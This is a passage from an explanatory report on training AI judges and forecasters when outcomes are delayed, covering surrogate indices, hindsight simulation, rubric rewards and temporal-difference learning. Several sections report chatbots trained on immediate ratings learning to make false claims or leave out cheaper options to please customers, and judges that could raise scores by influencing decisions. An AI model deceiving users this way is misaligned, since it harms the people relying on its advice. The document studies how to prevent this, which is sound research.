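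Sometimes no verdict can be accurate, because acting on it changes the outcome. Suppose engineers repair a server whenever the judge predicts a risk of failure above 50%, and the repair cuts the risk from 80% to 5%. Any prediction above 50% will be too high because it leads to a repair, and any other prediction will be too low because the risk stays at 80%. Retraining on these outcomes will make the judge switch back and forth between high and low predictions.

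One answer is to ask the judge to predict both the risk if the engineers do nothing and the risk if they replace the part. The judge can then be right about both, and the engineers can see whether the repair is worthwhile. Each server still provides an outcome for only one of the two predictions, so unbiased training again requires some randomness in what the engineers do.

Another answer is to score only the verdicts that nobody acted on. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed this in a design called the counterfactual oracle. For example, software could hide a random 10% of the judge's verdicts from everyone until the outcomes were known, and train the judge only on those. The judge can't improve its score by influencing people, because nobody reads the verdicts that are scored. In the server example, it would learn to predict 80%, the risk if nobody reads the warning, which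 is what the engineers need to know.

The drawback is that one server in ten gets no warning, which may be as unacceptable as random approval when a failure is grave. If engineers learn from the published warnings which type of server is risky, they will also start repairing servers whose verdicts were hidden, which defeats the purpose of hiding them. And even if a committee decides which plans to run without seeing the judge's verdicts, the plans it rejects still have no outcomes to use as labels.

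## Early indicators and simulated outcomes in place of waiting

Some outcomes can be observed, but too late to be useful. A job-training programme may take nine years to show its full effect on employment, but officials have to decide much sooner whether to expand it. In such cases, a developer can train a judge on an estimate of the outcome, based on early measurements of what really happened or on a language model's simulation of what might happen.

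### The surrogate index

In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome. (The surrogate scoring rules used in Replication Markets differ from this method, despite the similar name.) The method needs two sets of records. The old records contain early measurements S, such as maths and reading scores, and the late outcome Y, such as whether each student finished high school. The new experiment records the same early measurements and who received the treatment W, such as a smaller class. Both sets can include background facts X.

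The surrogate index is the average late outcome in the old records among people with the same early measurements and background:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Researchers look up this value for everyone in the new experiment. If they assigned the treatment at random, the estimated long-term effect is

E[μ(S, X) | W = 1] − E[μ(S, X) | W = 0]

Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the old records, each extra maths point goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra reading point with a rate 0.3 points higher. With a linear index, the predicted effect on the graduation rate is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3, or 2.6 percentage points.

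The method rests on three assumptions. The treated and untreated groups must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. Early measurements must predict the late outcome in the same way in the new experiment as in the old records. The most demanding assumption, surrogacy, is that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measurements, so that once S and X are known, the treatment adds no information about Y. Nobody can test surrogacy with these two sets of records, because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome.

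Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California that had already run for nine years. They set aside the late outcomes from one site, Riverside, and built an index from three other sites. Using six quarters of data, the index came close to the programme's real nine-year effect on employment. The estimate's standard error was also 35% smaller than with the real outcomes, because the index leaves out later chance events unrelated to the programme.

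### When early results mislead

Suppose in a school's old records, 80% of students who passed an autumn quiz also passed the summer exam, compared with 30% of those who failed the quiz. A new teaching plan raises the share who pass the quiz from 50% to 70%, so the index predicts that the exam pass rate will rise from 55% to 65%. But if the plan only drills students on the quiz questions, the 20 extra students in each hundred who pass the quiz still have a 30% chance of passing the exam, so the exam pass rate stays at 55%. If the drilling also replaces useful lessons and lowers everyone's chance of passing the exam by 5 points, the index predicts a gain of 10 points when the true effect is a loss of 5. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox.

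Using more early measurements can improve predictions of a delayed outcome. Athey and colleagues give the example of clicks on an advert, which predict purchases well unless the advert is clickbait. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website should reduce the error.

The index can be wrong even if the whole effect passes through the early measurements, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out. Diligent students tend to do well on both the quiz and the exam. Perhaps only 20 points of the 50-point gap in exam results come from knowing the quiz material, and the other 30 come from diligence. A plan that really teaches the material to 20 more students in each hundred then raises the exam pass rate by 4 points, but the index predicts 10.

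For an AI judge, the treatment is the plan it assesses. Surrogacy then means that once the early results are known, the plan's content adds no information about the late outcome. Training a judge on the index would not teach it to detect flaws that show up only later, such as a software design that works well for a month and becomes impossible to maintain after two years.

When the index is right, though, it is a better training label than the final outcome. Suppose a plan has a 70% chance of success, and early results will move the index to 90% or 50% with equal probability. A judge that answers 70% gets the best expected Brier score whether it is scored against the index or the final outcome. But the index has a variance of 0.04, compared with 0.21 for the outcome, so luck affects the judge's training much less when the index is the label.

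### Early indicators on recommendation platforms

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared early predictions with later results at Netflix. It used 14 days of data to predict effects at day 63 in 200 randomised tests, which had 1,098 arms in total (the different versions of the service that users saw). The predictions were based on early values of the same metric that the company wanted to predict, and the statistical conclusions drawn from them agreed with the 63-day results about 95% of the time.

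The index did less well at finding changes worth launching. Of the changes with a significant positive effect at day 63, it identified 79% by one of the study's figures and 65% by the other. If most changes do little, the index can agree closely with the late results and still miss many successes. For example, if 10 of 100 changes deserve a launch and the index misses 3 of them and wrongly selects 2 others, it agrees with the late result 95% of the time but finds only 70% of the successes.

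Spotify wants to recommend new podcasts that people will still be playing over the following 60 days, but a new show has no 60-day data. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses early listening as a signal. It learns from older shows how each day's listening relates to the 60-day total, then updates its estimate for a new show, and its uncertainty about that estimate, as listening data arrive. Each day of listening is informative, whereas the delay models used in advertising learn only that a purchase hasn't happened yet. The system did better than one that didn't use early signals in a randomised test on the live service, and Spotify now uses it.

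Predicting the late outcome from early data can work better than maximising early outcomes. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), customer-targeting policies trained on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing policy. But after the first month, an index that predicted 18-month revenue from early data gave estimates of the treatment's effect that were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue.

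*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where experts from 15 online platforms agreed that an effect rarely changes sign between the short and the long run, and that the early value of the target metric is often hard to beat as a predictor. But they listed content quality among the exceptions. When Facebook switched off ranking rules against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month and less active after two years. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time had fallen by 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above that of a comparison group after three months.

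These exceptions matter for AI judges because an appealing but unreliable answer resembles clickbait. Training a policy on an early indicator also encourages it to raise the indicator without improving the outcome. One participant gave the example of a company where people who return after seven days tend to be active after sixty. A team there might send everyone a notification every seven days, and more people would return after seven days, but their return would no longer predict whether they were active after sixty.

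Workshop participants preferred to use past experiments, rather than ordinary user records, to learn how early results relate to late ones, because busy users score highly on both. In a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, methods based on ordinary records often gave biased estimates of the effect of adverts, sometimes with the wrong sign. However, learning an index of early measurements from experiments alone requires at least as many long experiments as there are measurements in the index, and few companies have enough.

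### Rating advice after a simulated outcome

Hindsight simulation uses simulated outcomes, so it doesn't wait even for early results. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed it in *RLHS* for training chatbots that give advice. Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and asks a shopping chatbot which of three models has it. If the chatbot falsely says the cheapest one does, a customer who rates the conversation immediately will probably be pleased. The rating depends on how the customer expects the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot has influenced that expectation. Training on such ratings therefore rewards claims that make people too optimistic.

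In hindsight simulation, the customer chooses a product and a language model, called the world model, simulates the result of the purchase. The customer then rates the chatbot with this result in view. Liang and colleagues express the difference as two expected values of the customer's utility:

- immediate feedback averages over the states of the world that the customer believes in after the conversation
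- hindsight feedback averages over the states that the world model considers likely, without using the conversation as evidence

The chatbot can still influence which television the customer buys, but it can't improve the simulated result by making false claims about the one they bought.

Liang and colleagues expect the method to help even if the world model makes mistakes. Suppose a suitable purchase is worth +1 and an unsuitable one −1, and the simulation gives the wrong result 20% of the time at random. A lie that leads to an unsuitable purchase receives an average reward of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6, while honest advice that leads to a suitable purchase receives +0.6. The errors reduce the advantage of honesty from 2 to 1.2 but don't reverse it unless the simulation is wrong more than half the time.

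The argument is weaker when the errors follow a pattern. Suppose the chatbot and the world model are copies of one language model, and both wrongly believe a certain television has 8K resolution. The chatbot recommends it sincerely, the simulation shows a satisfied customer, and training reinforces the mistake. Running more simulations doesn't help because they all contain the same error. Even a chatbot without that false belief would learn to recommend the television, since the simulation overrates it. Hindsight simulation removes one reason to deceive customers, but it can't correct a mistake that the world model shares.

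### What happened to satisfaction and utility

Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Each conversation involved three made-up options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the features but the customer could not. For each task, the team collected 10,000 training comparisons, in which a simulated customer talked to two chatbots and chose the better service. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as both the customer and the world model.

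True utility was −1 if the customer bought something without the required feature and 0 if they bought nothing. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1. PPO first trains a separate reward model on the comparisons, while DPO trains the chatbot on them directly.

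| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate, DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| After simulated outcome, DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Immediate, PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After simulated outcome, PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After simulated outcome, PPO, chatbot's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while true utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable and would have been better off buying nothing. Hindsight made utility positive, but 0.18 is still far below the 1 that a customer gets from the cheapest suitable option. The restaurant and course experiments showed the same contrast.

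The last row comes closest to testing shared errors. The chatbot's own, smaller model simulated outcomes less accurately than the large one, but utility was only slightly lower. This is encouraging, but the simulated outcome depended mostly on whether a product had the required feature. The features were made up for the experiment, so the two models had little opportunity to share false beliefs about them. Medical or investment advice would be a much harder test.

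In the main version of the method, customers learn only about the product they bought, so the chatbot can deceive them by leaving out better options. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The trained chatbot mentioned only a suitable $950 model and left out a suitable $770 one. The purchase met the requirement, so the customer saw no reason to complain about the simulated outcome, even though the utility was 0.81 instead of 1. A version that revealed all the options' features afterwards would expose the omission.

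### Tests with people and on other tasks

In the human study, 200 participants each shopped in one of ten scenarios. Half used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with hindsight. They rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then keep or return it.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
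|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot. The reported p-values for the other differences are tiny, but they probably overstate the evidence. The researchers generated the chatbots' answers to the ten scenarios in advance, so the 200 participants did not produce 200 independent conversations. The hindsight version did consistently better across scenarios, which supports the overall result. Still, the study was a five-minute exercise with imaginary purchases, so participants did not experience the real consequences of a bad choice.

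The team also checked whether the simulated customer behaved like real ones. Its preferred shop matched the majority choice of 30 people in all ten scenarios, though with so few scenarios the true match rate could plausibly be as low as about 70%. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) found that simulated students who were supposed to hold a particular misconception responded in much the same way whether or not the feedback addressed it. Many seemed to drop the misconception and solve the problem again. A simulated customer that did the same might see through false claims that would fool a person, and the training would then miss the harm those claims cause.

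Training on the shopping conversations also affected unrelated tasks. On TruthfulQA, which asks a model to choose between a true answer and a common falsehood, the hindsight version beat both the original model and the immediate-feedback version. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether models can recognise made-up information, the original Llama-3-8B scored 57% and the hindsight version 58%, while the immediate-feedback version fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Hindsight training brought a larger gain on TrustLLM, another set of hallucination tests, where the average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50.

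Later work supports the account of the problem more than the proposed solution. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) used the same shopping data and 2,400 new scenarios, and found that training on human feedback made models more indifferent to the truth.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people change their minds about ordinary chatbots' advice after real use. For two weeks, a browser extension asked eight people to rate their conversations, then asked again when they opened a related email, on average 44 hours later. Trust fell in 32 of the 71 conversations with both ratings and rose in 8. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy a chatbot had described, then learned that it had been repealed.

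Trust fell by an average of 0.38 points out of 5, much less than the 1.09-point fall in satisfaction with the immediate-feedback chatbot in the shopping study. The evidence is also weak because the p-value was 0.045, the researchers tested five kinds of rating, and all 71 conversations came from the same eight people. Nor does a related email show that anyone had followed the advice. No follow-up study has yet compared a chatbot trained on ratings that people gave after real consequences with one trained on simulated ones.

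### Which real outcomes each method still needs

A surrogate index can't be used until late outcomes are available from earlier cases. An index for nine-year effects requires records that go back nine years, so it saves time only from the second programme onwards. It also needs early measurements from every new case, and a plan that an AI judge blocks produces none. Hindsight simulation requires neither late outcomes nor early measurements, so a developer could use it to estimate how blocked plans would have turned out. But then none of the training signal comes from the real world, and the estimates can't be more accurate than the world model that produces them.

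Both methods need checking against some real delayed outcomes. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that companies can't validate an index without running at least a few long experiments, and that there is no substitute for a good one. A few hundred real outcomes would be enough to measure a simulation's overall accuracy, but finding the cases it consistently overrates requires more. If the simulation is right about 80% of the time, 25 outcomes for one type of product would give an accuracy estimate for that type with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way.

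Liang and colleagues prove that if a rater observes N steps of consequences, the comparison between two answers can be wrong by at most γᴺ⁺¹(r₁ − r₀)/(1 − γ), where r₁ and r₀ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step and γ is the weight each step gets relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, ten steps leave a possible error of 3.1 on a scale that runs to 10, while fifty steps leave 0.05. This bound covers only the consequences after the last observed step and assumes that the observed ones are accurate. A developer can simulate fifty steps as easily as ten, but can't check the fiftieth against reality until it happens.

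## Assigning credit when the outcome comes late

An outcome is usually a single number, but it may follow pages of reasoning, several revised forecasts, or verdicts from more than one judge. The developer has to decide which of these to change and by how much.

### Judging a decision by its result

People are bad at ignoring luck when they assess a decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. The students already knew the risk, so the death was no evidence about the quality of the decision. Across seven matched pairs of cases, the average gap was 0.70.

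*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. They rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a death. Only 44 participants said the outcome shouldn't count, and even they gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 against 0.96). Most of the others thought it should count, so their ratings matched their stated view. A developer who pays people to grade an AI judge's reasoning should therefore hide the outcome from them.

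Outcomes can be relevant when the evaluator knows less than the decision-maker did. A developer is often in this position, because they can't tell from a judge's 90% verdict whether 90% was justified. Suppose the judge's 90% verdicts are either sound, and 90% of those plans succeed, or overconfident, and only 60% do. The developer considers both equally likely. One failure lowers the chance that the verdicts are sound from 50% to 20%. If the next nine plans succeed, the chance rises to 91%. A developer who had overhauled the judge after the first failure would probably have damaged a sound one.

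Under the log score, training pushes the log-odds of a 90% verdict by y − p, which is −0.9 after a failure and +0.1 after a success. For a well-calibrated judge, nine of these verdicts succeed for every one that fails, so the pushes cancel out. The penalty for failure becomes too heavy if this balance is upset, for example because a developer studies failures more closely than successes. Baron and Hershey remark that commissions of inquiry don't usually look into policies that turned out well. If the training data include every failure but only a third of the successes, they contain three successes per failure, and the judge learns to give 75% instead of 90%.

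### Grading the steps before the outcome arrives

When a long chain of reasoning gets one reward at the end, good and bad steps receive the same credit. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* adds that training on a known outcome may teach a model to write reasoning that explains the result, whether or not the evidence available at the time supported it. One alternative is a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader applies to the reasoning without knowing the outcome.

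Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, base part of their case for rubrics on 150 attempts by leading AI systems at 30 forecasting questions. Attempts with reasoning errors picked the right outcome about as often as attempts without them, and the researchers conclude that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. But the errors may have mattered little to those forecasts, and 30 questions are too few to tell.

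Their system divides the work into segments. After following one line of research, the model records its current probabilities, the reasons for them, its evidence and the questions still open. The software then deletes the raw search results, and the model continues from this record, called a belief state. A second model, GLM-5.2, grades each segment on its searches, evidence, inferences, probabilities and record-keeping. Each area has three criteria worth 0 to 2 points, and the average becomes a reward between 0 and 1. A serious fault, such as an invented fact, lowers the reward to −1.

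Chai and colleagues first trained a 35-billion-parameter model on 4,730 example segments. They then trained it with rubric rewards on 680 questions that hadn't resolved yet, so training didn't have to wait for the outcomes. The table gives Brier scores on later questions. The Polymarket figures for the two versions with one rubric score per attempt are calculated from the reported gap to the market's score.

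| Version of the model | ForecastBench, 229 questions | Polymarket, 126 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| One rubric score per attempt, PPO | 0.197 | 0.238 |
| One rubric score per attempt, GRPO | 0.179 | 0.162 |
| Belief states, trained on examples only | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Belief states, rubric score per segment, PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Belief states, rubric score per segment, GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |

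The PPO version with belief states beat all the larger models in the comparison, including GPT-5.5 (0.184 and 0.205), although Polymarket's own prices did better still, at 0.134. The rubric's contribution is less clear. On the Polymarket questions, belief states alone improved the original model to 0.193 without any training, and the examples brought it to 0.162. If score differences have the spread of 0.15 used earlier for forecasting tournaments, the margin of error is about 0.02 on ForecastBench and 0.03 on Polymarket. Of the four gains from adding segment-level rubric rewards, only PPO's gain on ForecastBench is larger than the margin of error.

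The two versions with one score per attempt had neither belief states nor the example training, so the table can't isolate the benefit of grading segments separately. More importantly, none of the versions trained on outcomes, so the experiment shows that a model can improve without outcome labels but not that rubrics work better than outcomes. The models could also find market prices while searching, and in one published example the GRPO version used a Polymarket price to raise its forecast.

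Research that satisfies a rubric may not improve the forecast. On ForecastBench, the GRPO version's average confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9% between its first and last belief states, but its Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.176 to 0.183.

### Noise against bias

Chai and colleagues prove that an ideal rubric would give the same average update as the final outcome, but with less noise. The ideal score for a segment is the change it makes to the expected final reward. Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of reaching the right answer, and a good search raises this to 70%. The ideal rubric gives the search +0.1. A final reward of 1 or 0, measured against the earlier 60%, gives it +0.4 70% of the time and −0.6 the other 30%. These scores also average +0.1, but with a standard deviation of 0.46.

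A real rubric has errors, and grading more cases won't remove the consistent ones. If the grader always scores this type of search 0.1 too high, perhaps because such searches look thorough, the error stays at 0.1 however many it grades. The average final reward over n cases has a standard error of 0.46/√n, which falls to 0.1 after about 21 cases. From then on, outcomes are the more accurate guide. Rubrics are therefore most useful while outcomes are scarce, and a developer should check the rubrics against outcomes as the outcomes come in.

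*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes a similar tradeoff, in which using market prices instead of outcomes as feedback reduces variance but adds bias. Prices change while a question is open, so they give more frequent feedback than the outcome, but they also reflect traders' mistakes and herd behaviour.

Researchers tried to divide up late rewards long before they used language models as graders. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict the final total reward from the sequence of actions so far. They then rewarded each action by how much it changed that prediction, so an action that raised the predicted total from 4 to 7 got 3 points. This method, called reward redistribution, keeps the total reward the same, so the best strategy doesn't change. In tests on Atari games, it helped most where rewards came late.

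Chai and colleagues' ideal rubric has the same form, a difference between successive expectations. RUDDER learns only from completed sequences, so it divides the credit better but doesn't shorten the wait for the outcome. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) mentions a simpler method that gives every action an equal share of the credit.

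### Learning from the next forecast

Temporal-difference learning lets a predictor learn before the outcome is known. A checkers program used it as early as 1959, and *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gave the first formal results about it. In Sutton's example, a forecaster predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, the method immediately raises forecasts for days like Monday, without waiting for Saturday's weather.

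Suppose a judge gives a plan a 30% chance of success, then 50%, then 80% as evidence comes in, and the plan succeeds. The table shows the error that each method uses to correct each forecast.

| Forecast | Waiting for the outcome | Using the next forecast | Mixture, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.7 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| 0.8 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

No forecast follows the last one, so all the methods compare it with the outcome. The errors in the third column add up to 0.7, the full error of the first forecast. If the method passes every change back in full to all the earlier forecasts, the total corrections are the same as when waiting for the outcome, which Sutton proves for linear models that update once per sequence. The mixture multiplies each change by λ for every step it is passed back. With λ = 0.5, the first forecast's correction is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3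 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.4.

If the judge makes three forecasts a year apart and the outcome comes a year after the last one, the judge can start learning from the second forecast after one year instead of waiting three years for the outcome. The method requires the judge to reassess each plan as evidence arrives, because a judge that gives only one verdict has no later forecast to learn from. The method saves no waiting time on past events whose outcomes are already on record.

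Learning from the next forecast can also reduce the effect of luck. Sutton imagines a new position in a board game that leads to a familiar bad position, from which players lose 90% of the time. In the first game with the new position, the player happens to win. A learner that uses only the outcome rates the new position as good, while one that uses the next forecast gives it about a 10% chance of winning. Likewise, a judge trained on many plans whose pilot studies failed could mark down a new type of plan as soon as its pilot failed, even if that plan later succeeded.

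The drawback is that the judge may train on its own errors. Suppose it gives every plan with a successful pilot an 80% chance, although only 50% of them eventually succeed. Each successful pilot then pulls the earlier forecast towards 80%. Final outcomes will eventually correct the 80%, but the earlier forecast improves only when more plans go through the pilot stage. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that, with delayed rewards, the number of updates needed to remove such a bias can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

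A judge can also be consistent and wrong. If it forecasts 60% at every stage, successive forecasts never differ, so it learns nothing until an outcome arrives. Sutton's method moves the earlier forecast towards the later one. A developer who instead rewarded the judge for keeping the two close would be encouraging it never to change its forecast.

### Several verdicts behind one result

Suppose one AI judge approves the design of a software release, another approves its security, and the release fails. One way to divide the blame is to ask what would have happened if one judge had rejected the release and the other had still approved it. If the release needed both approvals, either judge could have stopped it, so each gets all the blame. If one approval was enough, neither could have stopped it alone, so neither gets any. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages each approval's effect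 over every order in which the approvals could be added, and it gives each judge half the blame in both cases.

When the outcome doesn't depend on the judge's verdict, a developer can calculate the score that any other verdict would have received. An election result, for example, is the same whatever the judge predicted. GRPO relies on this when it compares several forecasts of one event. But if a security judge approves software that engineers would have partly rewritten after a rejection, nobody can observe how the rewritten version would have performed.

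Even knowing how the rejected option turned out can mislead. In Baron and Hershey's experiments with monetary gambles, people judged a choice more favorably when the rejected option turned out badly, although that outcome was also luck. The comparison should therefore use each option's average result over many similar cases.

An experiment can provide those averages if the developer randomizes whether a judge's verdict is used, as with random approval of blocked plans. Suppose a random 100 of 1,000 plans get a standard default in place of the budget judge's verdict, while the other judges work as usual. If 62% of these plans succeed, compared with 70% of the rest, the budget judge seems to add 8 percentage points to the success rate. The standard error is about 5 points, so even 1,000 plans leave doubt about whether this judge helps. The experiment also measures only the judge's average value,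 so it can't show whether a particular verdict was good.

To assign credit to a particular verdict, the developer needs a causal model, which estimates how the result would change if one of its causes changed. A hospital might use one to estimate how long waits would have been if the budget judge had rejected a plan to hire more nurses. But managers often hire extra nurses when the hospital is busy, so the records may show longer waits in months with more nurses. If the model treats this pattern as an effect of hiring, the developer will blame the judge for approving the plan. Comparing the model's estimates with results from plans where hiring was decided at random would reveal the error.

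## What changes between the verdict and the outcome

Even when an outcome is reported on schedule, training on it can teach a judge something out of date. Suppose a coding agent plans to move a company's records to a new database. An AI judge gives the plan a 70% chance of working, and the company reports the result a year later. By then the company's systems may be different, the agent's developer may have replaced it, and the judge may have gone through several rounds of training. The company may also have changed what it counts as a successful move.

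### Telling four kinds of drift apart

All four changes can make the judge's scores worse, so the scores alone don't show which one happened. A developer can separate them by varying one thing at a time:

| What changed | What goes wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The world | Plans that used to work now fail, or the reverse | Test one frozen judge on old and new plans from the same agent |
| The agent | The judge has learned the strengths and mistakes of a model nobody uses | Test one frozen judge on old and new agents' plans for the same tasks |
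| The judge | The label grades a verdict that the current judge might not give | Run the current judge on the stored case and compare the two verdicts |
| The label's meaning | The same facts would now get a different label | Resolve a sample of old cases again under the new rule |

Cases already on file are enough to compare two judges or two labelling rules, but not to detect a change in the world. That requires outcomes for new cases, which arrive as slowly as the old ones did. *DT-GOL* (Wang and You, 2026) calls the period before those outcomes arrive the "blind adaptation zone". In its example, labels arrive 500 steps late and the data change at step 5,000, so the model has no labels from the new conditions until step 5,500. If a judge's outcomes take a year, a recession that begins in January won't affect its training until the following January.

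Some changes in the world affect only how often plans succeed. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) separates this effect from a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Suppose a judge approves 80% of the plans that will succeed and rejects 70% of those that will fail. If the success rate falls from 60% to 30%, the judge's accuracy drops from 76% to 73%, even though it distinguishes good plans from bad ones as well as before. If its accuracy drops to 65% instead, the lower success rate explains three points of the drop, and the other eight are due to the judge becoming worse at telling good plans from bad ones.

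Retraining the judge leaves a backlog of unlabeled verdicts from older versions. A late label is usually used to grade the prediction the model made when the case arrived, as in *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026). With 500 questions a day, as in FutureWorld, and a one-year delay, 182,500 verdicts would be waiting for labels at any time. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) shows that, for algorithms that change steadily, the regret (excess loss) with delayed feedback is the ordinary regret plus a term for how far the predictions move while feedback is outstanding. Delay therefore harms a slowly changing judge less, but such a judge also adapts more slowly when the world changes.

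A judge's score can change suddenly when the meaning of the labels changes. If a benchmark's maintainers correct the answers to 6% of its problems, a judge that had learned all the old errors would fall from, say, 90% accuracy to 84%, even though the judge hadn't changed. Reinterpreting a resolution rule has the same effect, for example if a resolver starts counting one-sided truces as ceasefires. The developer can relabel old cases only if the original evidence was kept. *Online Continual Learning with Dynamic Label Hierarchies* (2026) studies a related problem, in which new categories appear but the scheme that organises them is updated late. The longer a model trained with the outdated scheme, the worse it performed and the more serious its mistakes became.

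### How quickly the judged models change

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one measure of language models' ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that from February 2024 the lead changed hands 17 times and the median leader lasted about seven weeks.

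| Delay | Seven-week periods | Rise in the best score at the recent trend |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.6 | 1 point |
| One year | 7 | 14 points |
| Three years | 22 | 42 points |

The last column uses Epoch AI's estimate that the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, and the three-year figure assumes this continues. For comparison, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) scores 143, and Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) scores 158.

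The lead passes between companies, so replacements are less frequent for a judge that assesses only one company's models. According to the dates in Epoch AI's table, Anthropic replaced its Opus model five times between those two releases, or about once every eleven weeks. Even at that rate, a one-year delay would leave the judge with labels for a model five versions old.

How much this matters depends on what the judge predicts. A label recording whether a scientific finding replicated is still correct three years later, because replication doesn't depend on which model summarised the finding. But a judge that predicts whether an agent will delete a customer's files can become inaccurate when the agent changes. If the old agent deleted files in 10% of risky tasks and the new one does so in 1%, a judge trained on the old agent's record will overstate the risk tenfold.

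A judge of stable facts still has to assess arguments from new models. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how well judges do this, using olympiad mathematics problems, whose correct answers never change. They trained judges to pick the correct answer from a pair, using answers from older models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems, then tested them on answers from newer models that solved 42% to 50%. All nine judges, made by training three models with three methods each, did worse on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

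Part of that drop isn't due to outdated training, because the same three models lost 2.7 to 4.7 points between the older and newer answers before anyone had trained them as judges. The newer models' mistakes are probably harder to spot. A better measure of the loss from outdated training is how much the judges gained when trained on the newer answers instead, which ranged from 0.3 to 7.6 points and averaged about 4. The gain was smaller, at 1.3 to 4.4 points, on exam questions that depend more on knowledge. Many of the older and newer models were only about one generation apart (Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, for example), so the loss could be larger after a delay of three years.

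### What late labels cost

Continual learning is the study of models that keep training on a stream of new data. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Csaba, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured what happens when the labels arrive late. At each step, the model classifies a batch of new images, then trains on labels for images from a fixed number of steps earlier. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost because of the delay on three tasks, and how much of that loss the team recovered by choosing old training images that resembled the new ones.

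| Task | Loss, 10-step delay | Loss, 100-step delay | Recovered, 10 steps | Recovered, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where someone took a photo | 4.4 | 8.5 | 33% | 16% |
| Which landmark a photo shows | 7.9 | 9.4 | 100% | 87% |
| A student's gender in a school yearbook photo | 5.0 | 34.0 | 1% | 0% |

On the location task, the longest delay cut accuracy from 20.2% to 11.7%. Changes in the world probably explain little of this drop, because the delay was so short. The dataset has 39 million photos from 2007 to 2014, and the model classified 128 at each step, so 100 steps would cover about one day if the photos were evenly spread. Another explanation, which Csaba and colleagues mention, is that images of the same category tend to arrive in bursts. A model with fresh labels can then guess that the next photo comes from the same place as the last few. If many questions about one election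 arrived together, an AI judge could also gain from fresh labels in this way without getting better at assessing arguments.

The yearbook photos are a closer match for slow outcomes. They run from 1930 to 2013, and delays of 10 and 100 steps correspond to about 3 and 34 years. Around 1970, long hair became common among male students and accuracy fell at every delay. The model with a three-year delay recovered almost as quickly as the one with immediate labels, but models with longer delays recovered later.

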